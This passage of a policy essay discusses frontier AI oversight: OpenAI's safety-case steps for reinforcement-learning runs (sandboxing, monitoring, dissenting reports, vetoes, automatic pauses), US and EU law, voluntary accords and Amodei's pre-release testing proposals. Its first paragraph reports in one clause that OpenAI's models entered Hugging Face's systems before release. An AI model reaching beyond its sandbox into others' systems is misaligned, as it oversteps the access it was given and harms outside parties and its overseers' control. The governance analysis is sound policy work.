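OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Requiring this during training makes sense because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they entered Hugging Face's systems.

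卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives the main steps:

1. The training team explains how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, keep the model in its sandbox and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
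4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

The dissenting report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the automatic pause doesn't depend on a manager being willing to interrupt valuable work. Both improve on a review just before release, but they don't cover the whole life of the model, because reinforcement learning comes after a long first stage of training on text and other data.

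OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI describes the difficulty fairly, but its position means that a training run may continue with documentation that falls short of a safety case.

Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case, but employees' freedom to disagree matters as much as the procedure. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. OpenAI told reporters that the three had broken rules on sensitive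 information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

### What the law requires

No American law requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. One aim is to collect evidence for stricter rules later. This is sensible when nobody knows which rules would work, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

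The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can act against a model it considers dangerous, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, those it uses only internally.

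The US government has relied on voluntary schemes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines an executive order from June 2026 that set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before selected partners receive the model. The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on AI companies for money.

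*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

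Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed adding evaluators who work inside the companies and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

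The wait would apply to a company's own use of the model, which rules about release don't cover. Its value would depend on what the evaluators did with the time. If they just watched for serious incidents and saw none in 90 days, they could conclude only, by the rule of three, that such incidents probably happen less than once a month.

Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why its leader should have so much influence over the rules. That is a good reason to give the decision to an independent body, which Amodei's plan partly does. Building such a body will take work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that OpenAI's proposal for regulation depended on measurement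 methods, threshold definitions and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

### "No one would fly on an aircraft tested this way"

Critics of AI companies often compare frontier models with aircraft, and Amodei does so too. He calls cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, because all of them are useful but can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. The argument against releasing models on present evidence has three premises:

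1. A badly designed frontier model could kill many people, as a badly designed aircraft could.
2. The maker of such a product should have to show an independent authority that disasters will be acceptably rare before people depend on it.
3. Developers of frontier models have not shown this.

If all three are true, companies should not be releasing these models.

Developers have not shown that disasters are acceptably rare, and few people would claim they have. OpenAI concedes this by describing safety cases as an aspiration. No American authority is responsible for receiving such a demonstration.

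The dangers of aircraft and AI models are harder to compare. An aircraft that breaks up in flight kills its passengers, while most mistakes by an AI model harm nobody. A model's worst effects usually depend on a criminal, a careless customer or an unusual chain of events. But passengers choose to fly, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Amodei thinks the strongest systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules.

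An analogy can also be useful when the two things differ greatly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and found that such comparisons can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even where nobody could copy the original policy. Aviation similarly offers a good model of who should decide and when, but its tests won't necessarily work on AI.

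Most of the dispute concerns whether approval should come first. One objection is that nobody has agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18 per cent

To keep the total risk to 1 in 1,000 per year, regulators would have to limit the risk from each release to about 1 in 20,000. They could choose a figure, as Concorde's regulators did, but no existing test can show that a release meets it. They could still require particular safeguards and refuse models that lack them, without claiming to know the exact risk.

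New models also appear quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a two-year certification process would approve models only after they were obsolete. Regulators could examine only the changes from the previous model, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developers don't expect. Fast turnover makes certification harder, but companies choose that pace, and it gives each model less time to build up a safety record, which strengthens the case for checking it before use.

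AI developers object that they can't slow down alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits on capability, but it hasn't settled where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. Competitive pressure explains why a company might release a model too early, but it doesn't make the model safer. It is a reason for a rule that binds every company. The objection is stronger between countries, because American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

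Finally, delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a new medicine, and a similar wait for AI models could hold back treatments that the models might help discover. But Amodei worries more about slow approval of the products that AI makes possible than about slow approval of AI itself, and the wait he proposes would last weeks. Regulators could also let medical researchers use a model under supervision while deciding whether to allow its general release.
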